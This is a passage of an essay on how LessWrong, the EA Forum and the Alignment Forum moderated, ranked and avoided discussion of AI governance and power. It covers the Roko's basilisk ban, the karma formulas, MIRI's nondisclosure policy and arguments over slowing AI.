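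In the months that followed, a user called waitingforgodel asked for a consistent public policy on moderation and an apology for the "chilling effects" of Yudkowsky's actions. After another deletion, waitingforgodel announced in *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* a website that would list posts as they disappeared from LessWrong. David Gerard, who handled press enquiries for a charity, wrote that the site had become one "where posts get disappeared", and that people on such sites have to check statements of fact for their political implications. A lawyer trained in the United States disagreed, arguing that government censorship is serious because governments are powerful, whereas the owner of one blog can close only one outlet among many. That is true of most blogs, but it was less true of LessWrong in 2010, when somebody with an argument about the goals of a superhuman AI had few other informed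 audiences.

The dispute also prompted an explicit argument about power. Someone speaking for the Singularity Institute, tired of accusations that it might deceive its donors, wished for a "low-politics conversation". Another user answered that the matter was entirely political, since Yudkowsky had censored an idea about what a future dictator might do. If the institute was the only organisation working on Friendly AI, this user continued, then it controlled everybody's future, and people had more reason to demand openness from it than from the US government. Critics say the forums neglected very nearly this question, but a member raised it on LessWrong because of a deletion.

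The ban did stop discussion of Roko's basilisk on LessWrong. In 2012 one user wrote that it was preventing an interesting debate about why Roko's argument fails, declined to say more because of the policy, and offered to edit the comment if it had already gone too far. Outsiders could still talk freely, and Slate and the website RationalWiki portrayed LessWrong's members as believers in the basilisk while the members had little chance to reply. The ban was over by 2015. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a LessWrong post written after it ended, blames much of this legend on the site's moderation. The post also recommends several papers on decision theory and on how to give AI systems good goals, so research on the surrounding questions had carried on. Waitingforgodel and the other protesters described damage to trust in the site but named no governance research that anyone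 had abandoned.

### The 2012 deletion policy

Late in 2012 the user CronoDAS published a post that, according to one reader, openly advocated violence against specific people. CronoDAS withdrew it after other users objected. Yudkowsky then proposed a rule letting moderators delete anything that advocated or "asked about" violence against identifiable real people or groups. Posts about trolley problems and aliens were exempt. The rule also covered posts about breaking laws that the authorities actually enforce against middle-class people, which included kidnapping but not marijuana.

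Yudkowsky argued that talk of violence makes violence more likely, and that it made LessWrong look bad. People also kept claiming that the Singularity Institute's ideas implied attacks on AI researchers, and he wanted a policy he could point to in reply. He told users that he wasn't holding a vote, but asked them to point out predictable consequences he had missed.

Many of the examples users offered were political. One user asked whether arguing for taxes or gun control would count as advocating violence, since both rest on the threat of force by the state. Another pointed out that communists advocate revolution and that the blogger Mencius Moldbug advocated a coup, so moderators could delete arguments for either political philosophy. Others asked about wars and nuclear strategy. One critic asked readers to imagine what the rule would have forbidden 50, 100 or 250 years earlier. A defender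 of the rule used slavery as an example, and said that a group planning to free slaves would be right to stop its members from shouting the plan in the town square. Someone replied that arguing for the morality of freeing slaves, even by force, wouldn't have been foolish.

In a later discussion of moderation, a user added that a ban on advocating violence can restrict one side of a dispute more than the other, since members could criticise an Israeli attack on Gaza but not defend one. Another user thought LessWrong would lose little, because it wasn't a political site and its recent discussion of Gaza hadn't been productive, but eventually conceded that the ban shouldn't extend that far.

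Two of the questions from 2012 concerned AI directly. One user asked about a hypothetical by the writer Gwern that involved bombing the chipmaker Intel. Another asked whether the rule would cover a discussion of compelling an AI researcher, "by all means necessary", to keep research away from the military. The answer, apparently from Yudkowsky, was yes, with a complaint that it was a bad idea in the first place. Whether the military should have a researcher's work is a question of power, but the rule applied only because the questioner had included force. A member could have asked how to persuade the researcher, or how a law might restrict the military, without any risk of deletion.

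One commenter in this thread described a post that the proposed rule may have prevented. The commenter was tempted to write about how a person should act when political violence threatens: which groups to support, when to obey the law, and how to estimate the danger. Normally they would have published it and, if it was a bad idea, learned from the downvotes, but under the proposed rule they couldn't tell whether moderators would let it stand. One would expect a vague boundary to have this effect, although the commenter didn't say whether they gave up on the post.

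Yudkowsky later published a longer policy setting out the informal rules he had been following. It covered spam, harassment, trolls and information hazards, and it included a clause on subject matter that was potentially much broader than the rule on violence. The clause described LessWrong as being about rationality. Side conversations were usually harmless, but moderators might delete whole threads if people continued with another topic after being asked to drop it. Read literally, this covered any political subject, including AI governance.

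Some users found the policy ordinary, and one suspected that hardly anyone would have thought much about it if it had been in place from the start. Wei Dai, a cryptographer whose work on decision theory had built on Yudkowsky's and, by some accounts, improved on it, objected. He had run a mailing list for more than a decade with almost no moderation and without trouble. He attributed the disagreement to differences of values and personality that discussion couldn't resolve, and said he felt powerless to do anything about it.

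LessWrong members still argued about politics, including falling birth rates, in the *Politics Discussion Thread January 2013* (2013) and the *Politics Discussion Thread February 2013* (2013). A participant in the January thread observed that the site's political discussions were mostly about which beliefs to hold and why, and seldom about the practical side of politics. If the participant was right, LessWrong had too little of the political thinking that governance research needs, even when members had a thread for discussing politics freely. In that case, the deletion policy is unlikely to explain the shortage. Members' interests explain it better, unless earlier rulings had already driven away the people who cared about practical politics.

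### Two posts off the front page

The EA Forum's removal of a candidate endorsement from its homepage in 2024, which followed its written policy, is the case with the best-documented timing. On 5 November, the day of the US presidential election, *The elephant (and donkey) in the room* (Rendall, 2024) compared the two main candidates on five criteria. On AI, the first criterion, it said that one candidate supported at least some regulation and the other wanted "to let it rip". The other criteria were nuclear arms control, pandemics, climate change and responsibility to the rest of the world. After about an hour the post had 23 karma. Moderators then moved it to the Personal Blog category, and according to Rendall it began to attract less attention. When he asked for a justification, the reply was a link to the forum's politics policy.

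The post eventually reached 29 karma, only six more than it had in its first hour. Lower visibility probably explains some of the slowdown. But posts often collect votes fastest when they are new, and this one was out of date by the next morning.

The move hid very little discussion of AI governance. Rendall gave the subject one sentence, and the few commenters hardly discussed it. In the comments on *The elephant (and donkey) in the room*, one reader dismissed a linked article about AI as a hyperbolic opinion piece, disputed what Rendall had written about vaccines, and worried that effective altruism would become a wing of the Democratic Party. Another replied with predictions about vaccines and NATO. This was the partisan quarrel expected when the policy was written, though a polite one. The written policy would also have kept a post supporting the other side off the homepage, such as *The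 EA case for Trump 2024*, which had readers imagine that they were casting the deciding vote.

In a LessWrong post from 30 November 2026, *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, garrison (2026) argued that people in AI safety worry too much about partisan allies. In garrison's view, a politician who takes up a popular policy gains support and the policy loses none. As an example, garrison recalled that right-wing users had praised Senator Bernie Sanders for opposing Flock's surveillance cameras while also insulting him. The post also argued that President Trump might be the one person able to pause development of the most advanced AI, and that persuading him would take heavy engagement in politics. On the day it appeared, LessWrong displayed it as a Personal blogpost, with six karma and no comments.

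The label doesn't show that anyone demoted the post. Under LessWrong's 2019 rules, every new post starts with that label, so one seen on the first day may not reflect any decision. A moderator might also have read the post and left it where it was, which the frontpage rules would have supported because the post names current politicians and urges a strategy. The evidence doesn't settle which of these happened. Unlike Rendall, who could see that his post had lost its place and could complain about it, a LessWrong author whose post never gets promoted may not know whether a moderator has looked at it.

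### Removals that nobody noticed

People remember these cases because somebody protested, and people protest most about strange or insulting rulings. The cases therefore can't show how often moderators acted against posts on governance. To measure that, someone would have to review every decision over a period, including decisions not to promote a post, and compare governance posts with technical posts of similar quality. The website that waitingforgodel planned would have recorded deletions but missed demotions, which later became the usual way of handling politics.

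The user Houshalter, commenting on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, made the same point about censorship in general. People hear only about the attempts that fail, so the basilisk could be a rare failure among many quiet removals. Houshalter cited a Reddit technology forum where a program deleted every post about Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. LessWrong's software at the time was derived from Reddit's. Another user replied that regular members would soon wonder why nobody ever answered them. That is plausible for someone whose every comment disappears, but less so for someone who loses an occasional post on a single subject.

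Some posts were removed without a moderator's ruling. After the basilisk affair, Roko deleted another of his own posts because someone had privately suggested that it gave a bad impression. Other users wrongly assumed that moderators had deleted it. The private suggestion had the same effect as a moderator's deletion, and the removal became public only because people were already watching Roko.

Posts that people decided not to write are even harder to find. The author who hesitated over an essay on political violence and the user who wouldn't explain why the basilisk fails both mentioned it in 2012 because Yudkowsky had invited comments on his rules. A researcher who abandoned a draft about who should control AI would have had no such occasion to mention it.

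## What votes, promotion and membership put before readers

A post can drop out of sight without any action by a moderator. Software turns readers' votes into a score, and low-scoring posts move down the homepage until few visitors scroll far enough to find them. Nearly every post on LessWrong and the EA Forum goes through this ranking, so it has probably affected what people read far more often than the deletions and demotions that caused protests.

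### From a vote to a place on the page

LessWrong users can click once for a normal vote or hold the button down for a strong one. The value of either depends on the voter's karma, the total for everything they have written. According to a table by site programmer jimrandomh and other contributors, a normal vote is worth 1 point, or 2 from a user with at least 1,000 karma. A strong vote is worth 1 point from a newcomer, 3 at 100 karma, 6 at 1,000, 10 at 25,000 and a maximum of 16 at 500,000. The EA Forum's *Vote strength* page has the same table. Before that forum's relaunch in late 2018, every vote counted for one point, according to a commenter on *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy*.

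A user commenting on LessWrong's *Vote strength* page remembers that the team introduced vote weighting partly to stop waves of new users from swamping the site's culture. A member of the team has similarly argued that elsewhere on the internet, whoever turns up when a post becomes popular dominates the vote, which makes the result hard to interpret.

Some EA Forum users object that the weighting gives insiders too much say. *Revisiting the karma system* points out that the people with the most karma tend to be the most active users, who are probably the most committed effective altruists. Its author could cast strong votes worth 5 points after publishing fewer than a dozen full posts. In the comments on *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, one user was shocked that insiders could have 16 times an outsider's voting power, though another had just noted that nobody on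 the EA Forum had 25,000 karma, so the largest vote anyone could cast was worth 9 points.

Weighting votes by karma could preserve the balance of subjects a forum began with. If early members mostly upvoted decision theory, the people who wrote about it gained the strongest votes, and those votes would count for more than the votes of a political scientist who joined ten years later. But high-karma users may be just as interested in power as a subject as newcomers are. Votes are anonymous, and neither forum has published a comparison of how the two groups vote on different subjects.

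To turn karma into a position on the homepage, LessWrong adapted a formula from Hacker News, a technology news site. The version in *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW* is:

score = karma / (age + b)^a

A post's score rises with its karma and falls as it ages, and the constants *a* and *b* control how fast it falls. LessWrong's team gave no values for them there, but *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) lists the ones Hacker News used: *a* was 1.8 and *b* was 2, with age in hours. (Hacker News also raised the number of votes to the power of 0.8, which made very high totals count for less.)

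If LessWrong used the same two constants, a six-hour-old post with 10 karma would score 10 divided by 8^1.8, or about 0.24. A newcomer's normal vote would raise the score to 0.26, and it would take about 26 minutes to fall back to 0.24. A strong vote from a user with 1,000 karma would raise it to 0.38, and the fall back would take almost two hours and 25 minutes. But age soon outweighs votes. A day-old post with 100 karma would score 0.28 and rank below a two-hour-old post with only 4 karma, which would score 0.33. Different constants would change these times, but the experienced user's vote would still affect the score for longer than the newcomer's.

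The first few votes therefore matter a great deal. A member of the EA Forum's staff has acknowledged that a few early downvotes can push a post off its homepage before most people see it, so chance plays a large part in which posts get past about 10 karma. This harms posts on every subject, but those that anger some readers are probably the most exposed. Upvotes and downvotes also cancel out. One EA Forum user pointed out that a post with 50 points up and 30 down has the same karma as one with 20 up and none down, although the first has interested many more people. An article on which government would be most likely to abuse advanced AI could easily divide voters in this way.

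In 2013 Hacker News pushed down any story with "NSA" (the US agency that intercepts communications) in its title, and severely penalised "controversial" stories once they had 40 comments. It later dropped the NSA penalty. LessWrong's published formula has neither kind of penalty, so it doesn't single out political posts. But by default the site boosts posts tagged "Rationality" or "World Modeling", a change the team made when AI posts seemed about to crowd out everything else. This puts posts on technical alignment and AI governance at the same disadvantage, although a general piece about how states or companies behave can get the boost if it is tagged "World Modeling".

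The formula also works against LessWrong's own rule favoring timeless content. In *LW Frontpage Experiments!* (2024), the team admitted that showing mostly recent posts gives people a strong incentive to discuss the latest content. A post about a new AI bill would gain from this incentive if moderators let it onto the frontpage, but they have a reason to keep it off because it depends on the news.

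To fix this, the team had software recommend posts based on what each user had read. In early tests, users clicked on 20 to 30 per cent more of what they saw, but mainly because the software had found the posts with the most provocative titles, such as "If you weren't such an idiot...". The team then required half of all recommendations to be more than a year old and only a fifth to be less than a month old. By mid-2024, recommendations made up half of the default list for logged-in users, so about a quarter of what they saw there was more than a year old. If LessWrong's members did neglect questions of power in earlier years, a list drawn partly from the archive would pass some of that neglect on to new readers. The team published click rates but no breakdown by subject.

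### Subjects on which everyone has an opinion

The best evidence that karma favours some subjects comes from the EA Forum. In January 2023 two of its staff reported that all ten of the previous year's highest-karma posts were about the effective altruism community, although such posts had received less than a third of all karma. They attributed this to more people feeling able to vote on community posts. A post on forecasting interests forecasters and one on farm animals interests people who work on animal welfare, but both groups have opinions about the movement they belong to. Most votes are upvotes, so a post with more voters usually gets more karma. It then stays on the homepage longer and collects still more votes.

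The staff gave the example of an author who writes about a flaw in randomised trials and gets a few appreciative comments, then writes a quick post about the forum's font and gets a lot of karma. If this happens repeatedly, the author may come to believe that readers care more about fonts. The staff worried that thousands of users were learning the same lesson. Critics of the politics norm describe the same mechanism. But the staff offered it as a plausible account and didn't measure whether any author had changed subject.

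If the argument also applies to politics, votes may favour the political posts that the rules hold back. Most readers have an opinion about a presidential candidate or the head of an AI company, and few need training to express it. Rendall's endorsement gained 23 karma in about an hour before moderators took it off the homepage. A paper on how inspectors could tell what a data centre was being used for would have a much smaller audience, as would a proof in technical alignment. So karma probably helps political argument but does little for specialist research on governance, which is much of what critics say the field lacked.

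Not everyone thought this was a problem. One EA Forum user argued that high karma is useful because it tells a general reader that a post is interesting and easy to follow. The user thought that high-karma posts are seldom bad, but that many good posts get little karma because they are technical or few people saw them. Another user asked who the staff were to decide which posts were more important.

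The forum already separated the two kinds of post. *The Frontpage/Community distinction*, in which moderators updated the rules in May 2019, reserved the Frontpage for ideas that would still be relevant in five to ten years and gave a new idea about AI policy as an example. Organisational news, disputes over how the community was run, and posts arguing that a particular organisation should pay more attention to something went in a Community section. Moderators said they would remove comments on such matters from Frontpage discussions. Under these rules, an author could ask on the Frontpage how a company's board should be able to restrain its managers, but would probably have had to use the Community section to ask whether effective altruists had become too close to one AI company.

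The forum later replaced the separate section with a tag that lowered a post's ranking. From June 2022, logged-out visitors, new accounts and anyone who had never changed their filter settings saw Community posts ranked as if they had half their karma. Community posts still took all of the year's top ten places, in a year that ended with the collapse of FTX, one of the movement's largest donors. In early 2023 the staff therefore moved Community posts from the main list to their own section of the homepage.

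Lizka reported in *Design changes and the Community section* (2023) that after a little over a month, engagement with Community posts hadn't fallen significantly compared with other posts. Discussion of a critical TIME article had reached 159 comments, and Community posts were still consistently the most viewed. Of the 45 people who answered a survey about the change, 73 per cent rated it 5 or higher on a scale from 1 to 7. The staff kept the section and collapsed it by default, so first-time visitors would see only its heading.

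These results are weak evidence about the effects of visibility. One commenter pointed out that before-and-after figures can't show what caused a change, and suggested giving the new design to a random group of users. A staff member replied that they had wanted to test one change that way, but running two versions of the whole redesign would have been too much work. The survey respondents may also have been unusually keen users.

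Some months later, a staff member said the section had probably reduced engagement with Community posts, but that there had also been less big news to discuss. Total time spent on the forum had stopped growing, and nobody had established why. The same staff member compared posts good enough for the forum's email digest, leaving out the top few, and found that Community posts averaged about 100 karma and the others about 80. The comparison relied on one person's judgement of quality, so it is only a rough estimate of the advantage Community posts still had.

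One user worried that the section also hid criticism, because posts criticising effective altruism often carry the Community tag. He offered to check how often posts tagged as criticism also had the Community tag, but gave no figure. A staff member replied that criticism of the movement's ideas shouldn't carry the Community tag. Another person who sorted posts thought Community posts might even stay visible longer, since fewer posts competed for space in that section. The forum's figures don't separate posts about AI governance from the rest, so they can't show whether the change helped or harmed that subject.

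### Curation and the yearly review

LessWrong's moderators choose about three posts a week for curation and leave a comment explaining each choice. They look for posts that are especially well written, insightful, instructive or otherwise important, according to *LessWrong FAQ*, and the three latest choices appear in a separate section of the homepage. Ruby writes in the FAQ that curated posts are almost never announcements or news that won't matter in a few years.

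Curation could correct for popularity, because a moderator can pick a long, difficult post on how treaties fail that only twelve people voted on. But every curated post must first reach the frontpage, so curation can't promote one that moderators have already judged too political or too close to the news. The moderators' explanations are public, and someone could classify several years of curated posts by subject and compare them with the rest of the frontpage. Nobody has published such a comparison, so it isn't known whether moderators have favoured technical alignment over governance.

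LessWrong also holds a yearly review, in which members look back at older posts and vote on them. The delay should help work of lasting interest and hurt posts that did well only because of the week's news. *Site meta*, the site's list of posts about itself, includes one from January 2022 in which Raemon asked whether members wanted quadratic voting in the final phase. Under quadratic voting, each member has a fixed budget of points, and the points needed to support an item equal the square of the votes given to it. One vote uses 1 point, two use 4 and three use 9. Ten governance specialists could therefore put much of their budget behind one neglected post, though each extra vote would use more points than the last. Under ordinary voting, a larger group with a mild preference for another subject would easily outvote them. Nobody has measured whether the review has favoured either subject.

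### Who gets onto the Alignment Forum

Only members can post directly on the Alignment Forum, and everyone else needs a member to promote their work from LessWrong, so authors are selected before posts are ranked. On LessWrong, posts that appear on both sites carry an omega symbol and a warning that they may be especially technical.

Posts on the Alignment Forum have two scores, ordinary karma and Alignment Forum karma. A vote from someone with Alignment Forum voting rights changes both, while a vote from anyone else changes only ordinary karma. Readers can therefore see what specialists thought of a post separately from what the crowd thought, which the EA Forum's single score doesn't allow.

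The forum's descriptions of itself don't make clear whether a governance post qualifies. Habryka's launch announcement presented it as a place for technical research. Ruby's FAQ describes it as a hub for "AI Safety (aka AI alignment) researchers", which treats the two terms as synonyms and doesn't mention governance. A paper about international limits on AI training would belong there on a broad reading, since it aims to prevent severe harm from AI, but not on a narrow one. In practice, whichever members read the post on LessWrong decide, and at launch most of their organisations were known for technical work or for funding it.

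The promotion and membership rules probably push questions of power away from the Alignment Forum more strongly than karma does on the other sites. A governance researcher who isn't a member needs an alignment researcher to notice the post and decide that it is relevant, while a member can publish technical work without approval. The effect is limited because the post remains on LessWrong, where many of the same people read it. An author whose post isn't promoted mainly loses the omega symbol and the implied endorsement, which may matter most to young researchers deciding which problems senior people respect.

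### Votes and comments in place of referees

The Alignment Forum's builders hoped an online forum would provide faster and more thorough peer review than a journal. Critics of karma doubt that votes can do this. A journal editor chooses a few reviewers who know the subject and must give reasons for their verdict. On LessWrong, an upvote means "I want to see more of this", according to the FAQ, and voters need neither expertise nor reasons. One EA Forum user argued that most readers will never be qualified to judge a specialised post, although they can tell whether it interested them. LessWrong's team reached a similar conclusion from its data on recommendations, which showed that votes were rare and that readers gave them to posts with provocative titles at least as readily as to others.

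A new member of the EA Forum complained that their first two posts had been voted down without comment, and said it felt like the worst parts of high school. Another user guessed that voters had found the posts, at least one of which was short fiction, irrelevant rather than bad. That may have been the reason, but voters did not have to give one, as a referee would have.

Comments come closer to peer review, because commenters have to make an argument and the author can answer it in public. But a LessWrong user pointed out that readers mostly see the highest-scoring comments, which tend to be the early ones, so an expert who comments a week later may go unnoticed. Since 2022, LessWrong has let users vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, which should help good arguments for unpopular conclusions. Posts don't have this separate vote.

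Defenders of the forums can reply that few journals would have reviewed this work in the 2000s, and that forum readers can find a fatal error in an afternoon. People without a degree or an employer in the field can also take part, but LessWrong's moderators check new users' first contributions and reject some. The FAQ warns newcomers that they may be "quickly downvoted" if they don't know the site's background ideas. A political scientist might find those ideas harder to pick up than a programmer would, but could still publish within days and get answers from leading alignment researchers.

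The value of a forum's votes and comments depends on who is reading. An EA Forum user argued that research on economic development should be published where development economists will criticise it, because much of the feedback on the forum would come from students, animal welfare activists and AI researchers. The user thought this applied less to AI safety, since effective altruists did so much of the work there. That was true of technical alignment, but many of the people who knew most about treaties, regulators and company law worked outside effective altruism, so an essay on how to restrain an AI company could collect 200 karma before any of them had read it.

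## What researchers chose not to discuss in public

On a few subjects, well-known members of the rationality community chose not to write, or discouraged others from writing, although no rule required it. The plainest account of this is *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot* (2021) by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who once worked at MIRI. Critch wrote that influential thinkers in the community had for a time intentionally avoided "multi/multi dynamics", his term for situations in which many powerful AI systems serve many different people or groups, and that he had sometimes done so himself.

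### "Friendly to who?"

Yudkowsky called the kind of superhuman AI he wanted "Friendly", which left open whether it would be friendly to its builders, to their country or to everyone. In a message to a semi-private group, which Critch quoted with his permission, Yudkowsky recalled a "vague sense of assumed common purpose" among people who thought about AI alignment before Elon Musk entered the field. He called it a fragile equilibrium, which he had to defend every time "some wise fool sniffed and said 'Friendly to who?'" He held Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015, at least partly responsible for destroying it, though he said somebody with far less money might have done the same.

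Two participants admitted to the avoidance, which is better evidence than a critic's guess about their motives. But both did so years later, and neither named an essay or paper that had been withheld. Yudkowsky's message also implies that people kept asking the question, so he was describing a prominent figure's resistance to a subject that others did raise. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano read the message more narrowly, as a complaint about Musk acting to change who held power. That reading fits the remarks about Musk but not the one about the "wise fool," who had only asked a question.

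Yudkowsky had never hidden the fear behind this. As a commenter on Critch's post pointed out, one aim of Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for Coherent Extrapolated Volition was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over an AI's initial design. His published answer to "Friendly to who?" was, in effect, "to humanity as a whole", and he hoped that nobody would then need to seize the project. That answer takes a position on a question of power, but it offers little help if the builders reject it, for example because a company wants its AI to serve the shareholders.

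### Three premises for silence

The reasoning that Critch reported comes down to three steps:

1. Public talk about whose values a powerful AI will serve could set companies or governments competing to control it, and perhaps fighting over it.
2. The rationality community, and the Singularity Institute in particular, accounted for a large share of public discussion of advanced AI, so its members' choice of subject mattered.
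3. If they avoided this subject, a race would therefore be less likely.

Writing about AI seems to have helped start a race around 2015, which supports part of the first premise. The blogger Scott Alexander, who is close to the rationality community, set out the history in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (2022). DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg was an early proponent of AI safety who wrote his 2007 doctoral thesis on superintelligence. OpenAI's founders presented their company as protection against dangerous AI, and Alexander thought its creation had probably started a race with DeepMind. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* also credits "doomer" writings with inspiring Sam Altman to found OpenAI. Messages collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show that the founders had rivals in mind. Musk urged them to announce $1 billion in funding because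 $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending.

But the writings that moved these founders were warnings about how powerful and dangerous AI would become, and the community had always published those freely. A reader who believed that one AI system could overtake the rest of the world could see the advantage of owning it without being told. Avoiding the question of whose values would win therefore left the more provocative part of the message public. A defender of this silence could still argue that open talk of American or Chinese values before 2015 would have drawn governments in sooner, though there is no way to test this.

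The second premise was partly true before 2015. The institute had a large share of the discussion about superhuman AI because few others were writing about it, but the discussion was small and most academics thought it fringe. A LessWrong post probably would not have changed a defence ministry's plans. A few technology founders took the ideas seriously, so the premise is more plausible for companies than for states. By the time Critch wrote, it no longer held for either. OpenAI and DeepMind had much larger audiences than any forum, and the American and Chinese governments had made their own statements about the importance of AI. One commenter on Critch's post denied that the premise had ever justified silence, saying it was "blindingly obvious in 1995" that competition would shape the outcome, and that hiding from this fact would lead to dangerous mistakes.

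The third premise has the least support. This kind of silence works only while nearly everyone keeps it, and a single rich newcomer can end it. Yudkowsky knew the arrangement was fragile, and conceded that he might be "an optimistic fool" to think it had ever had a practical chance. Silence also means that if a race comes anyway, fewer people will have studied how rivals can restrain each other. Before 2015 someone could reasonably have accepted that drawback in the hope of preventing a race, but afterwards the race was under way and silence could no longer prevent it.

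Critch gave much the same reason for abandoning the policy. He said that avoiding the subject on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum would not make OpenAI and DeepMind merge or make governments take back what they had said, and that blog posts and papers were no longer likely to be what alerted governments. He left open whether the original fear had been sound or whether the community had been "hubristic" to think itself so important. More broadly, he argued that members had become biased against thinking about power at all.

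The avoidance probably affected what people researched as well as what they published. Critch described avoiding discussions, and discussion was how people on these forums found problems and collaborators. Neither he nor Yudkowsky mentioned any private work on competition. Another commenter searched LessWrong for "confidence building measures", steps rival states take to reassure each other that they aren't preparing to attack, and found five mentions. Two were the commenter's own, from 2011 and 2017, and two were incidental references in bibliographies. The search would have missed anyone who used other words, but a community afraid of races had good reason to study these measures and apparently wrote little about them under their usual name.

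Even after OpenAI had become a leading company, one user in the LessWrong thread *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* argued that people shouldn't discuss it in public forums. Others disagreed, and one replied that anyone judging forecasts and research plans needs to discuss what might increase the risk to humanity's survival, including OpenAI's actions.

### Research that MIRI kept private

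MIRI had meanwhile become secretive about its technical work. In November 2018 its director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update* that most new results would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep results inside the institute unless they explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety.

One of his reasons was a fear of information hazards, which had also motivated the basilisk ban. MIRI wanted to understand how to aim a powerful AI at a chosen goal, and Soares couldn't tell whether that understanding would also help people build such an AI. He illustrated the problem with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound to show how large the error could be. It doesn't speed anything up, and an AI safety result of that kind would be safe to publish. Probability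 theory can't sort photographs of cats by itself, but researchers used it to develop the machine learning that can. Soares thought a successful theory of alignment might resemble either one, and that it could take years to find out which. He therefore favoured delay, including "potentially very long delays" in some cases.

Soares also argued that secrecy would produce more research. He said MIRI's researchers avoided ideas whose consequences they hadn't had time to check. At closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside, they reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely. The evidence consists of reports by staff, including Soares, with no comparison of what they produced in open and closed sessions. If those reports are accurate, the prospect of publication had already been limiting what these researchers let themselves think about.

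Researchers also kept work private because writing for outsiders took time and few outsiders used the results. Soares noted that practising machine-learning researchers did not use logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. He compared MIRI's unfinished work to Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks, which most physicists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed Faraday's ideas into equations.

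Soares himself made much of the case against the policy. He expected substantial drawbacks: MIRI would find it harder to recruit, to get criticism from other scientists and to persuade donors that its work deserved money, while researchers elsewhere would lose the benefit of its insights. More seriously, outsiders can't tell whether a withheld result is dangerous, mistaken or trivial. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, a guide for donors on the EA Forum, described MIRI's mathematics as work that academics were unlikely to produce. If so, secrecy was unusually harmful because nobody else would publish the same results, but it was also more likely to keep dangerous ones hidden.

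MIRI continued to publish some of its work. Its *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced the policy alongside a list of new public posts, most of them on decision theory, and MIRI told donors that two more papers were on the way. Readers could also criticize the policy publicly. *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) linked to the announcement on LessWrong's frontpage and drew 12 comments there.

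The work MIRI withheld was technical and included software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, for testing ideas about new foundations for machine learning. MIRI's secrecy therefore made technical alignment look smaller than it was, and can't explain a shortage of posts about governance. The division of labour between MIRI and other groups explains more of that shortage. Soares quoted Anna Salamon, by then a member of MIRI's board, who described the institute as "mostly leaving questions of politics" and outreach to others. MIRI began working on policy some years later.

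Secrecy in governance research would matter more for the dispute over neglect, and Alexander came across some signs of it. In 2022 he wrote that whenever he asked people in AI policy what the plan was, they guessed that somebody else was working on it or that it might be secret. He accepted that they had reasons to keep quiet, but he didn't get the impression that the field had made many breakthroughs. If good work was circulating privately, counts of public posts understate how much governance research people did. But if even people in AI policy were only guessing that a plan existed, secrecy may have helped conceal that nobody had one.

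### The argument over slowing AI

Someone who believes that AI might kill everyone could try to make it safe or try to delay it. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, thought that her colleagues had put nearly all their effort into making it safe. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) wrote that they had historically "dismissed and ignored" proposals to slow AI actively, though they widely agreed that one shouldn't speed it up. She agreed with a LessWrong user called lc that there had been a "quasi-taboo" on the subject. She said that she could see only her own part of the field, and that people studied related ideas under other names, such as favouring safer lines of research over riskier ones. But she found no serious thinking that was explicitly about slowing AI now.

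"Taboo" may be too strong a word. In August 2022, four months before Grace's essay, Alexander wrote that the most common question from readers of his AI safety posts was why the movement didn't do more to oppose AI companies, and that the movement asked itself the same question "a lot". Posts on the subject were also popular with forum voters. By the end of 2024, lc's April 2022 post had 687 karma and 138 comments, and Grace's had 558 karma and 182 comments, according to LessWrong's *Slowing Down AI* page. These totals suggest that by 2022 readers were eager for the subject and the obstacle lay with people who weren't writing about it, though they can't show how readers would have received such a post in 2015.

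Alexander objected mainly that a campaign against AI companies would hurt the wrong ones. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had staff who cared about safety and could feel shame. If they slowed down, the lead would pass to companies such as Facebook that cared less. He asked readers whether they would rather see superintelligence come from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or, if American regulation held back every American company, from China in 2048. He made up the dates and admitted that a much longer delay could change the answer.

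Grace replied that people were too quick to assume they were in a race. She described a game between two players with ten units of wealth each. In an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has, so each does better by building whatever the other does. Grace then supposed that any building brings a 50 per cent chance of destroying everything. A player's average gain or loss becomes:

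| | The other player builds | The other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | −6 | −1 |
| **Hold back** | −10 | 0 |

The best choice is now to copy the other player. In general, if the chance of destruction is *p*, building alone brings 9 − 20*p* on average, compared with 0 if both hold back. If the other player builds, building brings −1 − 10*p* on average and holding back brings −10. Building is therefore always better when *p* is below 45 per cent, and holding back is always better when *p* is above 90 per cent. Between those values, the best choice depends on what each player expects the other to do.

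Grace stressed that the numbers were invented and that human extinction would be far worse than a loss of ten units. If each player would lose 1,000 units in the event of destruction, building alone would stop being worthwhile once the probability of destruction reached about 1 per cent. But a player who expected the other to build would still do better by building too, up to a probability of 90 per cent. Between those two probabilities, safety depends on whether rivals can convince each other that they will hold back. People who avoided discussing competition for fear of provoking it also avoided discussing how rivals could do that.

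Another of her models lets each side divide its effort between safety and speed. In one example, an AI that nobody had aligned has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and the opponent puts everything into speed. Putting everything into safety cuts a player's chance of finishing first from 50 per cent to zero. It is still the best choice, because half of the safety benefit passes to the opponent, who will win. Other plausible numbers make racing the better choice, so the model shows only that racing is not obviously right.

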